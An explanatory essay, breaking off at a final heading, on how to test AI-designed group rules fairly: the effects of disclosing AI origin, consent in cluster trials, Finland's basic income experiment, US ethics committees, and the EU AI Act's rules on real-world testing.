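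The study used active deception, giving 340 of its 698 participants false information, so the journal *Experimental Economics* would not have considered it. The deception served to separate two effects. Known humans and known bots differ in both their label and their behavior, so comparing only those two groups could not have shown whether the label or the behavior mattered.

The experiment has limits as evidence about AI-designed rules. The bots were partners in a game and could not set its rules. The researchers also collected the data between December 2017 and January 2018, when few people had talked to a capable chatbot.

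### Two different effects

A trial can measure the effect of an AI-designed rule either on people who are told that an AI made it or on people who are not. *The Janus face of artificial intelligence feedback* (Tong, Jia and colleagues, 2021) separated the effect of AI feedback from the effect of being told that it came from an AI. A large financial services company randomly assigned 265 employees to receive performance feedback from an AI or from human managers. It also randomized what employees were told about the source, so some were told that AI feedback came from a manager, and others that a manager's feedback came from an AI.

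Employees who received the AI's feedback performed 12.9% better than those who received the managers'. Employees who were told that their feedback came from an AI performed 5.4% worse than those who were told it came from managers, whoever had produced it. If the two effects multiply, employees who knew their feedback came from an AI would still have performed about 7% better than those who knew theirs came from managers. Disclosing the AI did less harm among employees who had been with the company longer. Surveys suggested that being told about the AI made employees trust the feedback less and worry more about losing their jobs to AI. The worry about jobs would hardly apply to a tenant waiting for a car charger.

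In that company the AI's rule won whether or not people were told an AI had made it, but telling people can also reverse the result. Suppose the housing association tests two charging queues, each with and without a notice saying who designed it. The invented numbers below are the average number of cars charged per night.

| Queue | Origin not mentioned | Origin disclosed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
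| First come, first served | 20 | 21 | +1 |
| AI-designed queue | 23 | 19 | −4 |
| Lead of the AI-designed queue | +3 | −2 | −5 |

In this example, residents follow the old queue slightly more carefully when a notice reminds them that their neighbors agreed on it. When they learn that a program ranks them, some stop unplugging on time. The AI-designed queue therefore wins by three cars if residents aren't told where either queue came from, and loses by two if they are told about both. A trial that disclosed the program but said nothing about the old queue would compare 19 cars with 20 and find a loss of one car instead of two.

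If the association didn't tell residents that an AI designed the new queue, the queue would charge 23 cars a night until they found out and 19 after that, compared with 21 under the old queue with its notice. Over a year, the AI-designed queue would charge more cars than the old one only if residents took more than six months to find out. The AI's role might have to stay secret even longer, because residents who found out for themselves might also resent not having been told.

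The shared-pool game could not separate these effects, because players under the simple rule also received a fuller explanation than players under the AI.

### Known AI partners

Later experiments have had mixed results on how people treat an AI they know about. The review *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) finds that people often cooperate less with a partner identified as artificial, but that AI does not consistently weaken or strengthen cooperation.

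The largest recent experiment, reported in *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, found that people earned less when they were presented to other players as AI. In the experiment, 2,234 people bargained in groups of three over 12 points per round, and any two could agree on a split without the third. The researchers passed some of these people off as AI. Players didn't know their own labels, so the labels could affect their earnings only through how others treated them. In groups with both labels, the supposed AIs earned an average of £0.73 per round and the others £0.88. Most of the gap arose because the supposed AIs received smaller shares in the deals they joined, and the rest because they joined fewer deals. Describing the AI as acting on behalf of a human made little difference.

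Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026), in *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, found no such penalty. Their 236 participants played in groups of three people and one program, which the researchers described as either a human or an AI. In each of ten rounds, players chose how many of their 100 tokens to put into a common fund. The label made no detectable difference to how much they contributed, and a statistical test ruled out an effect larger than five tokens. But players saw only the group's total, so they could not tell what the AI had done. The result may not apply to a program that decides who charges at six o'clock, because such a program is much easier to single out and blame.

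In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) found that people cooperated slightly more with an AI than with a human. In their laboratory, 234 people played a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Against the language model GPT-5.2, participants cooperated in 49% of rounds without chat, 84% when they could exchange messages before each game, and 85% when they could do so before every round. When people could chat before every round, they cooperated about eight percentage points less with a human than with the AI, but the difference was of borderline significance and was no longer detectable in the last three games.

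This contradicts Ishowo-Oloko's team less directly than it seems to. Nobody played with a human partner without chat, so the experiment can't show whether the penalty remains when people can't talk to the AI. The AI also opened cooperatively and rarely defected first, so people were responding to its good behavior as well as its label. The experiment does show that an openly identified AI can do at least as well as a person, which is closer to what an organization needs to know before using one.

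### Known AI managers, moderators and mediators

AI systems that pay, judge or moderate people are closer to AI-designed rules than bots in a cooperation game are. In *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation*, Dong, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) hired 382 players of the video game Minecraft to make an iron pickaxe. Each had three ten-minute attempts. After each attempt, a manager rated the player as a beginner, intermediate or advanced, which earned them nothing, 20 cents or 50 cents respectively.

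Workers with an AI manager were told, truthfully, "Your manager is an AI program". One AI paid an average of 18 cents per attempt, compared with 29 cents from human managers, but workers rated it no less fair and stayed just as motivated. They seemed to take a disappointing rating less personally when it came from a program. A harsher AI, which paid 11 cents, lowered both perceived fairness and motivation.

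The AI label may have made lower pay easier to accept, even though disclosure is usually meant to protect people. Dong and colleagues warn that employers could exploit this. But the experiment does not isolate the label's effect, because no worker received the AI's ratings unchanged under a human's name. In the closest comparison, human managers saw the AI's recommendations before deciding, and workers read only that their manager was human. Those workers did find disappointing ratings unfair.

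Other evidence on management is also mixed. The review *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes an experiment on Mechanical Turk in which workers under AI and human managers did not differ significantly in performance, motivation or how fairly they felt treated. In a survey by the same researchers, people strongly disapproved of replacing human managers with AI. In five other studies, some with a live manager based on the language model GPT-3, participants felt lower in status and reported more negative emotions under algorithmic management. An association that surveyed residents about "an AI queue" might therefore hear more opposition than it would meet in practice, but calm behavior would not prove that residents are content.

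Users may even respond better when moderation is automated. In *Who, Why, and How*, Zhou, Young and colleagues (2026) analyzed 11.8 million notices telling Reddit users that moderators had removed their posts. Users were more likely to keep posting without further violations after a removal by an account with "bot" or "auto" in its name than after one by a human moderator or a shared team account. The researchers suggest that an automatic removal feels less like a personal judgment.

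But nobody assigned these removals at random. About 55% of the bots' notices concerned problems with users' accounts, compared with 15% of those from individual moderators. The bots also had an advantage within each type of violation, but they may still have handled the easier cases. An account's name also doesn't show whether a trained model or a simple script made the decision.

The best recent evidence on mediation comes from *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (Hale and Gratch, 2026), in which 164 people played a seller in a dispute over a basketball jersey, with an AI mediator, an inexperienced human mediator or no mediator. AI mediators reduced negative emotions more than the human mediators did, and there was weaker evidence that they helped both sides get more of what they wanted. Participants were told only at the end which of the other parties had been AI,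 so the result is better evidence of the AI's skill than of how sellers would respond to a mediator they knew was a program.

### Whether a trial should match real use

One argument for disclosure concerns accuracy rather than ethics. If people will know about the AI when the rule is in real use, a trial that hides it measures a situation that will never occur. The housing association could hardly hide a program from 300 households for years, because residents would ask why they had moved down the queue and someone would have to tell them. It therefore needs the result with disclosure, a loss of two cars, and the gain of three without disclosure would be misleading.

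This argument is convincing for a final decision on whether to adopt a rule. At an earlier stage, an undisclosed arm (a part of the trial in which nobody mentions the AI) is also useful because, as its defenders say, it helps to isolate the rule's own merit. A board that saw only the disclosed figures would probably scrap the AI-designed queue. If it also knew that the queue had charged 23 cars when nobody mentioned the program, it would see that the formula worked and that the problem was how residents reacted to its origin. It could then try a better explanation or a way to appeal before giving up.

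That merit is hard to isolate, because people who aren't told where a rule came from still guess. Most residents would probably assume that the staff had designed the queue, and a few would suspect a program. *Rethinking AI-Mediated Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) reports an experiment with 24 groups, each made up of three senior members and one junior. In one version, an AI passed on the junior members' views without revealing whose they were. The seniors discounted these messages because they thought a machine had written them, and the juniors felt ignored. Participants who aren't told that an AI made a rule can make similar guesses, so researchers should ask participants at the end who they thought had made it.

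How well a rule for a group works depends largely on how people react to it. A drug may lower blood pressure whatever the patient thinks of the manufacturer, but a queue for car chargers gets more cars charged only if residents unplug on time. If residents will always know that a program designed the queue, any effect of their dislike of the program is part of how well the queue works.

One weakness of the argument for matching real use is that a company planning to conceal its pricing software from customers could use the same argument to justify concealing it in the trial. That would make the measurement more realistic, but it would not make the concealment acceptable in the trial or in real use.

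A realistic trial also has to use the wording that people will eventually read, since they may react differently to "an AI sets this queue" than to a page that explains the formula. The trial should last long enough for the novelty to wear off. The penalty showed little sign of fading over ten rounds of bargaining, but a short game can't show how residents would feel after a year.

### Designs that avoid false statements

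Researchers can study the effect of disclosure without deceiving anyone who hasn't agreed to be deceived. The table compares four trial designs for testing an AI-designed rule against one made by people.

| Design | What participants read | What it can estimate | What it cannot estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell everyone | Who or what made their rule | The AI rule's lead when people know its origin | Whether the rule or its label caused the difference |
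| Randomize disclosure | Half the groups under each rule read its origin, and half read nothing about it | The AI rule's lead with and without disclosure, and what disclosure changes | The effect of firmly believing that a person made the AI's rule |
| "A human or an AI" | Either may have made the rule | The AI rule's lead when everyone is equally unsure | The effect of knowing for certain |
| Authorised deception | A warning that the stated origin may be false, then a true or false label | The separate effects of the rule and the label, among people who accept the warning | How people would react to a label they had no reason to doubt |

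Telling everyone is the simplest design and best matches open use. Randomizing disclosure answers more questions but needs more groups. If a trial that told everyone needed 80 buildings, one that randomized disclosure would need 160 to compare the two queues that precisely both with and without disclosure, and 320 to measure the difference between those two comparisons just as precisely. Buildings should be far enough apart that the news doesn't spread to residents who weren't told.

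If participants are told that a rule came from "a human or an AI", that has to be true, as a similar statement was in the bidding experiment. It was false in *AI Feedback Enhances Community-Based Content Moderation through Engagement with Counterarguments* (2025), where people who wrote notes on misleading posts read that the expert reviewing their work could be a human or an AI. They then saw a label that named one or the other. An AI had written all the feedback, so the "human" labels were false too. Participants learned this in the debriefing.

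Researchers can also vary the odds that an AI made the rule and tell players the true odds. Suppose an AI makes the rule in 90 of one set of 100 games, and a person makes it in the other 10. In a second set of 100 games, the odds are reversed. Comparing the AI's games across the two sets shows how the same rule performs when players strongly expect an AI and when they strongly expect a person. But only ten of the AI's games come from the second set, so researchers would need many more games to get a precise answer.

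Ishowo-Oloko's team compares hidden bots to the screens behind which musicians audition for orchestras. But the jury knows what the screen hides, as players would if they read "a human or an AI". The team also points out that a machine cannot ask permission to pass as human without revealing that it is a machine, so people would have to agree to a general policy in advance. Researchers running a trial can easily arrange this by asking everyone for permission, including those who will get a rule made by people.

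Authorised deception would let researchers repeat the 2019 experiment, with the same four groups, on participants who had agreed to the possibility of false labels. Some people doubt such labels even without a warning. In the bargaining game, 9.2% of players said they had doubted that the supposed AIs were real, and 18.6% in the common-fund game had doubted the description of their group.

False labels also create a condition in which people believe that an AI made a rule that came from a person. Psychologists studying prejudice against AI need this condition to separate the effect of the label from the effect of the behavior, but most trials don't. The housing association, for example, will never have a reason to tell residents that an AI designed the first-come, first-served rule.

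## Who can consent for a group?

Someone can decline to install a browser extension without changing anyone else's feed. But a charging queue covers everyone who uses the chargers, so if one person refuses, the housing association cannot test a new queue rule without overriding that refusal.

### The arithmetic of unanimous consent

If each person agrees with probability 0.95, independently of the others, the chance that all *n* members of a group agree is 0.95<sup>*n*</sup>. The chance falls quickly as the group grows, even when almost everyone is willing:

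| People in the group | All agree, if each does so with probability 0.95 | All agree, if each does so with probability 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 81% | 96% |
| 30 | 21% | 74% |
| 200 | 0.004% | 13% |
| 300 | 0.00002% | 5% |

The association would have an even chance of getting a yes from all 300 households only if the refusal rate were about one in 430. Neighbors influence each other, so their decisions are not independent, and unanimous buildings are more common than the table suggests for the same average rate of agreement. But a building where everyone agrees may be unusually harmonious, and a queue that works there could fail elsewhere.

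A single refusal also changes the trial for those who agreed. Suppose 299 households accept the new queue and one insists on keeping its old booking rights. If the association allows this, that household can reserve the six o'clock slot weeks ahead, and the others no longer have the queue they agreed to. Otherwise, the household is in the trial against its will.

Medical researchers face the same problem in cluster-randomized trials, where they assign whole villages, schools or hospital wards to a treatment. *Ethical and policy issues in cluster randomized trials*, the plan for a large study of such trials, listed as an open question what researchers should do when at least one member of a cluster declines.

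### Five answers in use

| Answer | What it secures | Whom it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Individual consent before the groups exist | Everyone under the rule has agreed to take part | People who already belong to a group, such as tenants or a school class |
| A gatekeeper's permission | Somebody who knows the group can refuse a bad plan | Members whose interests differ from the gatekeeper's |
| Notice with a right to leave | People who object can act on their objection | People who miss the notice or have nowhere else to go |
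| Authorization by a public body | Officials who answer to voters take the decision openly | People with little political influence |
| A vote of the members | The rule has more supporters than opponents | The outvoted minority |

In the voting game between two referees, each player consented individually before the researchers sorted them into groups of four, so a refusal meant only one more invitation. At a 95% acceptance rate, about 211 invitations would fill 200 places. The association cannot replace residents who refuse, because its residents already live together.

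Some trials in existing communities still ask everyone. For *A single dose of azithromycin versus placebo for malaria in infants*, researchers in Mali sought agreement from the village, then the household, and finally the infant's caregiver, who made the final decision about treatment. Asking everyone works for a drug because a health worker can treat one infant and not another.

A right to leave a trial may let people withdraw their data without letting them avoid the rule being tested. In *Benzodiazepine-Free Cardiac Anesthesia for Reduction of Postoperative Delirium*, 20 North American heart surgery centers switched between two policies on anesthetic drugs. Ethics committees waived consent, and a letter told patients that they could keep their information out of the study. A similar opt-out from the charging trial would let residents remove their booking records, but they would still have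 to wait under the formula.

Patients had more control in *Routine Versus Clinically Indicated Replacement of Peripheral Intravenous Catheters in Adults*, a trial in Seoul. Wards replaced catheters either every 96 hours or only when there was a medical reason, but any patient could decline the study procedures or ask for a new catheter at any time.

A right to leave a test is also of little use to people who don't know they are in one. In 2011 a pilot in Massachusetts gave 7,500 households on food benefits an extra 30 cents for each dollar they spent on certain fruits and vegetables. The households received several notifications and a specially marked payment card. *Government Policy Experiments and Informed Consent* (MacKay and Chakrabarti, 2019) reports that four to six months later, only 62% said they had heard of the pilot.

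### What a gatekeeper may decide

The *Ottawa Statement on the Ethical Design and Conduct of Cluster Randomized Trials* (Weijer, Grimshaw and colleagues, 2012) contains the most detailed guidance on such trials, with 15 recommendations for health research. It is still current, though researchers are preparing an update.

Under the statement, people are research participants if they meet at least one of four criteria:

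- They are the intended recipients of the treatment or policy under test.
- The trial directly targets them by changing their surroundings.
- Researchers interact with them to collect data about them.
- Researchers obtain identifiable private information about them.

Residents under the new charging queue meet the second criterion even if the researchers see only anonymous booking records. Residents of the comparison buildings also count, because they may miss out on a benefit. A visitor who finds every charger occupied probably doesn't count, although the trial affects them too.

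The statement makes an exception that matters for AI systems that only advise. If researchers train doctors to follow the evidence more closely, the doctors are participants but their patients are not, because each doctor must still act in the patient's interest. That reason does not apply to a building manager who receives a suggested queue from a program, though a company might argue that the manager is likewise the only participant. The manager has no comparable duty to each resident and may approve the queue without reading it.

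Gatekeepers, such as a head teacher or a housing board, may permit or refuse a trial on behalf of the group, but may not consent for its members. Weijer and colleagues explain that proxy consent is for people who cannot decide for themselves, and that a proxy must know the person's values well. Neither condition holds for a head teacher and 40 members of staff.

A gatekeeper's permission for a trial is legitimate only if the gatekeeper's role includes authority over such decisions and the group's members recognize that authority. Researchers should also consult the members when a trial could substantially affect the group, though they may reject the members' suggestions if they have good reasons.

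Permission to enroll a group must be kept separate from its members' consent. *Cluster‐Randomized Trials in Emergency Care Research* (Kim, Schauer and Ciolino, 2025) discusses a trial of duty-hour rules in 117 surgical training programs. The program directors agreed to it, but nobody asked the trainee surgeons. A director may want longer shifts for reasons that trainees do not share. Under the Ottawa Statement, the directors could enroll their programs, but including the trainees required either their own consent or a waiver from an ethics committee.

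The statement's conditions for waiving consent are close to two of those in the US federal rules: the study poses minimal risk, and it would not be feasible without the waiver. Size and cost can make it infeasible to get consent, but the association could easily ask 300 households. It could better argue that residents could not meaningfully refuse, since the queue would apply to them anyway. The statement accepts a similar reason for waiving consent from professionals who work in teams.

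This has the uncomfortable consequence that a rule people cannot escape becomes easier to test without asking them. The limit on risk therefore has to provide most of their protection. A ten-minute delay would normally fall within that limit, but a delay that regularly left a nurse unable to drive to work might not. The association would then need everyone's consent, which it has almost no chance of getting, so it would have to change the formula or run a smaller trial with volunteers.

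A waiver of consent for the queue covers only the queue, so researchers who also want to interview residents should ask each one for consent. Posters about the trial are a courtesy and do not count as consent. Researchers also may not randomize whole groups just to avoid asking individuals for consent.

Researchers often explain their waivers badly. *Informed Consent in Pragmatic Trials*, a survey of medical trials published from 2014 to 2019, found that 85% reported obtaining consent and 7% reported a waiver or no consent. The reasons researchers gave for not obtaining consent fell short of the minimum criteria in international guidance. *Reporting of cluster randomised crossover trials* recommends that researchers state who consented and to what, because "participants provided informed consent" could refer to the doctors, the patients or only the people who answered a survey.

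### When governments may experiment without asking

Ontario enrolled people in its basic-income pilot only after they had consented. MacKay and Chakrabarti ask why it should need their consent, when the province could have introduced the same benefit by law without it. They build on an account of consent by Luke Gelinas, Alan Wertheimer and Franklin Miller. The argument has four steps:

1. The basic purpose of consent is to protect people's right to govern their own lives.
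2. Research that does not interfere with anything a person has the right to control therefore does not require that person's consent. A hospital may compare two disinfectant soaps without asking its patients, because the choice of soap belongs to the hospital.
3. A legitimate government has the right to decide matters such as class sizes and welfare benefits, and no resident has a veto over them.
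4. A government that tests such a policy on residents therefore infringes their autonomy no more than it would by enacting the policy.

The argument has two conditions. First, the institution that runs or authorizes the trial must have authority over the policy. An agency that could not enact a rule probably cannot test it either, unless the legislature approves. Second, data collection must respect people's rights, so officials who want blood samples or details of household spending still have to ask for consent.

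MacKay and Chakrabarti add that actual regulations should allow research without consent only if getting consent is impracticable, either because it costs too much or because it would bias the results. They regard this requirement as a safeguard, since researchers do not always behave well and asking people helps maintain public trust. They would also allow minor infringements of rights if consent is impracticable and the knowledge is valuable enough.

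Tennessee's class-size experiment passes their test. In 1985 the state legislature authorized researchers to assign pupils and teachers at random to small or regular classes in 79 schools. The school systems volunteered, but most parents and teachers did not consent individually. The state already decided class sizes, and the researchers collected much the same data as schools normally did.

Consent is more doubtful in a malaria trial in Pakistan, where teams sprayed insecticide inside more than 95% of the compounds in the treated areas with the agreement of village elders but not of individual residents. MacKay and Chakrabarti question whether any government has the authority to spray inside a home without the householder's consent, and they do not think such spraying is a minor infringement.

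One objection is that citizens have a right to take part in political decisions. MacKay and Chakrabarti reply that this right gives each citizen a vote but not a veto, since otherwise no government could collect a sales tax from someone who opposed it. Another objection is that a government may impose policies to educate or support people, but not to produce knowledge. They reply that governments often need such knowledge to educate and support people well. Both replies are convincing when residents can vote the government out, but weaker for residents who cannot vote, such as children and many immigrants.

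MacKay (2020) points out in *Government Policy Experiments and the Ethics of Randomization* that random assignment raises a separate problem of fairness, because it gives some residents a better deal than others. MacKay's solution is to require "policy equipoise", which roughly means that experts reasonably disagree about whether each policy in the trial is better or worse for participants than the one they are entitled to.

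The argument is weaker for private companies. A platform also has the right to change its product, but its users did not elect its managers. The housing association could say that it owns the chargers, as the hospital owns its soap. Ownership might justify choosing the order of the queue, but not overriding a resident's right to a parking space under the lease.

### Finland's compulsory trial

Finland tested a basic income in 2017 and 2018 on people who could not refuse to take part. Kela, the national social insurance institution, randomly chose 2,000 people aged 25 to 58 who were receiving basic unemployment benefits. Each received €560 a month, tax-free, even if they found work. The other 173,222 people in the target population were the comparison group.

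Olli Kangas, who helped to plan the trial, explains its design in *Making of the Finnish basic income experiment*. Participation was compulsory to avoid the bias that comes from studying volunteers, so the trial needed its own law. Preparing the law took most of 2016 and forced the planners to drop plans to compare several benefit levels and tax rates.

Before the bill reached parliament, Antti Malmivaara of the national health institute supported the experiment in principle but objected that the draft had not justified departing from informed consent (*Lausunto hallituksen esityksestä laiksi perustulokokeilusta*, 2016). Malmivaara asked for an ethics review beforehand and a fuller assessment of possible harms, including what would happen to people who changed jobs or homes because of the money and then lost it.

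Parliament's Constitutional Law Committee mainly examined whether the trial treated people equally. In *Valiokunnan lausunto PeVL 51/2016 vp* (2016), it accepted unequal treatment because the trial was temporary, had a legitimate aim, chose people at random and would not reduce anyone's existing benefits. It also noted that a trial of criminal punishments would intrude more deeply on people's rights.

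However, the committee required changes to the bill, which obliged participants to report information about their circumstances in terms so vague that they might not know what to disclose. The committee also refused to let computer code alone define who would be in the trial, and wanted the law to state the basis for the random draw. So the Parliament of Finland wrote into the act that everyone in the target group must have an equal chance of being selected and that Kela must publish the code before the trial began.

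Kangas reports that on December 20, 2016, every member of parliament except the five Christian Democrats voted for the bill. *Lessons from the Finnish Basic Income Experiment*, by Salokangas, Sirniö and colleagues, reports that Kela had already drawn the names on December 15 and that it informed participants on December 28, four days before the trial started. The participants had no realistic chance to influence parliament's decision about them.

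The trial largely meets MacKay and Chakrabarti's conditions. Parliament has authority over unemployment benefits, relying on volunteers would have biased the results, and the committee's objection to the reporting duty dealt with the main data problem. Policy equipoise is harder to satisfy. Participants could gain money but were not supposed to lose any, so experts could hardly disagree about which group was better off financially. Participants who found work ended up with about €5,900 more disposable income than people in the comparison group who found work. The government's best defence is that it had only €20 million and nobody was entitled to the new benefit.

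Compulsory participation improved the evidence because nobody dropped out, so the results apply to everyone on these benefits and not just to people who liked the idea. Salokangas and colleagues report no significant effect on employment in the first year. Participants worked 6.6 days more in the second year, but that figure is hard to interpret because a reform tightened the rules for the comparison group alone. Purchases of psychiatric drugs may have fallen by 8% to 11%.

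The trial has two limits as a precedent for AI-designed rules. One participant's €560 did not reduce anyone else's benefit, so parliament could promise that nobody would lose. The association cannot promise this, because a household that moves up the charging queue pushes another one down. Parliament also knew exactly what it was approving. If the act had let a program set each person's benefit to maximize employment, parliament would have approved a goal without knowing how much anyone would receive. The committee would not leave even a simple random draw to code, so it would probably have objected more strongly to such a program.

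### Whether a majority can consent for the minority

A vote lets the majority go ahead despite a member's refusal, but that member still has not agreed. The majority can do this only in matters that belong to the group. Residents might reasonably vote on the order of the charging queue if their association's rules give them control of the chargers. They could not vote to let a program track a neighbor's phone, because they have no right to share the neighbor's movements.

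The votes for the AI referee did not have to stand in for individual consent, because every player had consented and only four more rounds were at stake. Its narrowest overall win was with 54.5% of the votes. The same result among 300 households in the housing association would leave more than 130 under a rule they had voted against, for months and with no easy way out.

A vote also gives everyone equal weight, however much each person stands to lose. Suppose the new formula saves 280 households three minutes each per night but makes 20 households of night workers wait an extra hour each. If every household votes for the formula that gives it the shorter wait, the new one wins by 280 to 20, although total waiting time rises by six hours a night. Repeating the vote would not help the night workers, because they would be outnumbered each time.

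The association could require 80% support, or 240 votes. If each household had a 95% chance of favoring the formula, about 285 would vote for it, so this threshold would almost never block a rule that popular. It would protect large minorities but not the night workers, who make up less than 7% of households. They need a limit written into the rule that a later vote cannot remove during the trial, such as a guaranteed slot on working days.

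Players in the voting game had tried both referees before they chose, but residents who vote before a trial have only a description of the formula, or perhaps only of its goal. Their vote can reasonably authorize a short test with a fixed end date, followed by a second vote once they know how long they wait. With those limits, and if the risk is minimal, a majority vote is a fair basis for testing a shared queue. The researchers would still need each resident's agreement to interviews or the use of private data, and a waiver of individual consent for the queue if the trial counts as research.

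### What volunteer moderators can permit

The Reddit moderators who complained about the Zurich experiment partly meet the Ottawa Statement's test of authority. They make and enforce the forum's rules, which members accept in practice when they post. But members who follow a moderator's rule against insults don't necessarily trust that moderator to enroll nearly four million people in an experiment, and nothing suggests that they had given the moderators that power. This difficulty is common, and experienced trial researchers interviewed for *Researchers’ perceptions of ethical challenges in cluster randomized trials* described trouble finding anyone with legitimate authority to enroll a town or a social group.

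A moderator's refusal should therefore count for more than a moderator's permission, because refusal leaves members with the forum they chose to join, under rules they could read. Permission exposes them to something new, so the researchers would still need members' consent or a waiver. But gatekeepers can misuse a refusal. For example, a landlord might block a trial because it could reveal that the existing queue favors the landlord's friends. Residents should then be able to ask for the trial themselves.

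Reddit is a second gatekeeper, with authority over every forum on the site. It could profit from a new ranking rule that made one forum worse, so its approval should not override the moderators' objections. The moderators' interests may also differ from the members'. A program that removed posts automatically might save moderators hours of unpaid work but delete more of the members' harmless posts. Before agreeing to a test, the moderators could publish the plan on the forum and invite objections, particularly from members whose posts the program would be most likely to remove.

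## Who should approve and supervise a trial?

A head teacher or a forum moderator can refuse a trial, but few such gatekeepers have the time or training to check the plan, and even fewer can monitor the trial once it starts. A university committee, a company committee or a regulator may do this work instead, but sometimes nobody does.

| Overseer | Can refuse a trial | Can stop a trial | Main weakness |
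|---|---|---|---|
| US university committee, for research under the Common Rule | Yes | Yes | Never sees most company experiments |
| University committee that only advises, as in Zurich | No | No | Researchers can ignore it |
| Company committee | If the company lets it | If the company lets it | The company decides what it reviews |
| Regulator under the EU's AI Act | Yes | Yes | Covers only certain uses of AI |
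| Nobody | No | No | People learn of a harmful test from journalists, if at all |

The Common Rule lets US committees demand changes to a study, reject it, or suspend it if it breaks their conditions or causes unexpected serious harm. University officials can block a study that the committee approved, but they cannot overrule a rejection. Each committee needs at least five members, including one whose main interests are not scientific and one with no other tie to the institution. Supervision is weaker after approval. Since the 2018 revision, committees no longer have to re-examine most minimal-risk studies every year, so a committee that approved the charging trial in March might hear nothing more unless the researchers reported a problem or wanted to change the plan.

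DeepMind's own committee approved the voting game between two referees. Koster and colleagues describe the committee as run within the company "but staffed/chaired by academics from outside", which would give it more outsiders than the Common Rule requires of a university. But the description omits who appoints the members, whether the company can overrule them and whether they publish their decisions, which matter at least as much as where the members work. The committee also approved a study in which players did not know that one referee was an AI. A university committee might well have done the same, since the risk was small and everyone had agreed to play.

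### The reach of the US rules

The Common Rule covers research on people that a federal agency carries out or pays for. Some universities choose to apply it to all their research, and separate rules cover trials of drugs and medical devices, whoever pays for them. Most company experiments fall outside the Common Rule because the company uses its own money and can say that it is only improving its product, which does not count as research. Working with a university does not necessarily change this, as Cornell's decision about the Facebook experiment showed.

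The first reason does not apply in Maryland, where a 2002 state law requires all research on people to follow the federal rules, whoever pays for it. A company running the voting game there would therefore need a committee's approval or a federal exemption. The law also lets anyone ask to see a committee's minutes, and the state's attorney general can ask a court to stop a study that breaks the rules. Grimmelmann, the law professor who criticized Facebook's claim of informed consent, argues that Facebook and OkCupid both broke this law.

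The second reason still applies because Maryland uses the federal definition of research, but it is much harder to argue if a company publishes its results as a contribution to science. The law therefore puts the heaviest duties on companies that share what they learn, and a company can avoid those duties by keeping its results secret.

### Articles 60 and 61 of the AI Act

Under the European Union's AI Act, the rules for a trial depend mainly on the AI system's purpose, rather than on who funds the trial or whether the researchers want to publish. Article 60 sets conditions for testing "high-risk" systems on people in real life before the systems are sold or put into use, and Article 61 covers those people's consent.

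Annex III lists most of the high-risk uses that concern AI-designed rules. It covers only certain uses in each of eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democracy. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the list of uses is exhaustive, and a company cannot take a system off it merely by requiring a person to approve the decisions.

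Suppose a software company wants to test a program that allocates shifts among 40 workers in a warehouse. The current text of the Act, which a law firm has marked up in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), would take the company through these steps:

1. The company writes a testing plan that covers the test's aims, methods, place, participants, length and monitoring. It sends the plan to the national market surveillance authority, the body that enforces the Act in that country.
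2. The authority has 30 days to answer. If it stays silent, the plan counts as approved, but only where national law allows tacit approval. Elsewhere the company has to wait for a decision.
3. The company registers the test in an EU database and receives an identification number.
4. The company gives the warehouse all the information it needs to decide whether to take part, and they agree in writing on who is responsible for what.
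5. Each worker gives informed consent and receives a dated copy.
6. The test runs for no longer than necessary and for six months at most. The company can extend it once, by up to six months, if it notifies the authority beforehand and explains why.
7. Qualified people with the authority to act oversee the test, and it must be possible to reverse or disregard the program's decisions.
8. Workers can withdraw at any time without giving a reason or suffering for it, and can ask the company to delete their personal data.
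9. The company reports any serious incident. It must fix the problem at once, or suspend the test until it has done so, or end the test.
10. The company tells the authority how the test turned out, and is liable under EU and national law for any damage it caused.

Tacit approval is the weakest step, since an authority may stay silent because it lacks staff rather than because it has no objections. This is a practical risk at present, because member states have been slow to set up their authorities. The EU postponed other parts of the Act in July 2026 partly for that reason.

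The Act does not require anyone to submit the plan to an ethics committee either. It leaves in place any ethical review that other laws require, but a private company testing a shift program may not be covered by those laws. In that case, the authority would check the plan against the Act, but nobody would have to ask whether the knowledge gained is worth the trouble caused to the workers.

Police and other law enforcement bodies do not need consent if asking for it would prevent the test. In that case, neither the test nor its outcome may have any negative effect on the people concerned, and the tester must delete their data afterwards. A program that chose which drivers to stop could hardly avoid negative effects if officers acted on its choices, but it could run in the background while officers made their own decisions.

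The duty to report covers only serious incidents, defined as a death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law on fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A rota that discriminated against pregnant workers would probably qualify, but one that gave the same person every Sunday shift for three months might not. The testing plan therefore has to deal with lesser harms.

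Reversing a decision is also harder when a rule covers a group. If the program gives Ann the night shift and she successfully objects, somebody else has to work it, and the change has to be made before the shift. The warehouse could meet the requirement by publishing the rota a week ahead and keeping a few volunteers available for extra pay.

### Whether the Act leaves room for deception

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 61* requires that participants learn the "nature and objectives" of the test before they consent. They must also learn what inconvenience they may face, how long the test will last, that they can refuse or withdraw, and how to ask for the AI system's decisions to be reversed. The Act's definition of informed consent is broader, covering every aspect of the test that is relevant to a person's decision to take part.

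A company therefore cannot hide the AI, because it could not explain to workers how to challenge an AI system's decisions while letting them believe that a manager made the rota. Labelling a bot as a human, as Ishowo-Oloko's experiment did, would break this rule in a test under Article 60, and so would inventing a residents' committee.

Withholding some details seems compatible with the Act. The company could state the objective in general terms, saying that it is testing whether a program can share out shifts fairly and efficiently, without mentioning that it will also count how often workers swap shifts. It could also tell workers that some of them will be under the new rota and others under the old one, but not say who is under which until the trial ends. But if a worker would refuse to take part after learning that swaps will be counted, that information is relevant to the decision and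 the company has to mention it.

Authorised deception is harder to reconcile with the Act. A worker who signs a form saying that the stated objective may be false knows that they may be deceived, but still doesn't know the real objective. The Act contains no exception for such deception and doesn't give ethics committees the power that US committees have to waive or alter consent, so it would not be safe for a company to rely on the argument that the warning itself describes the nature of the test.

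### What changed in July 2026

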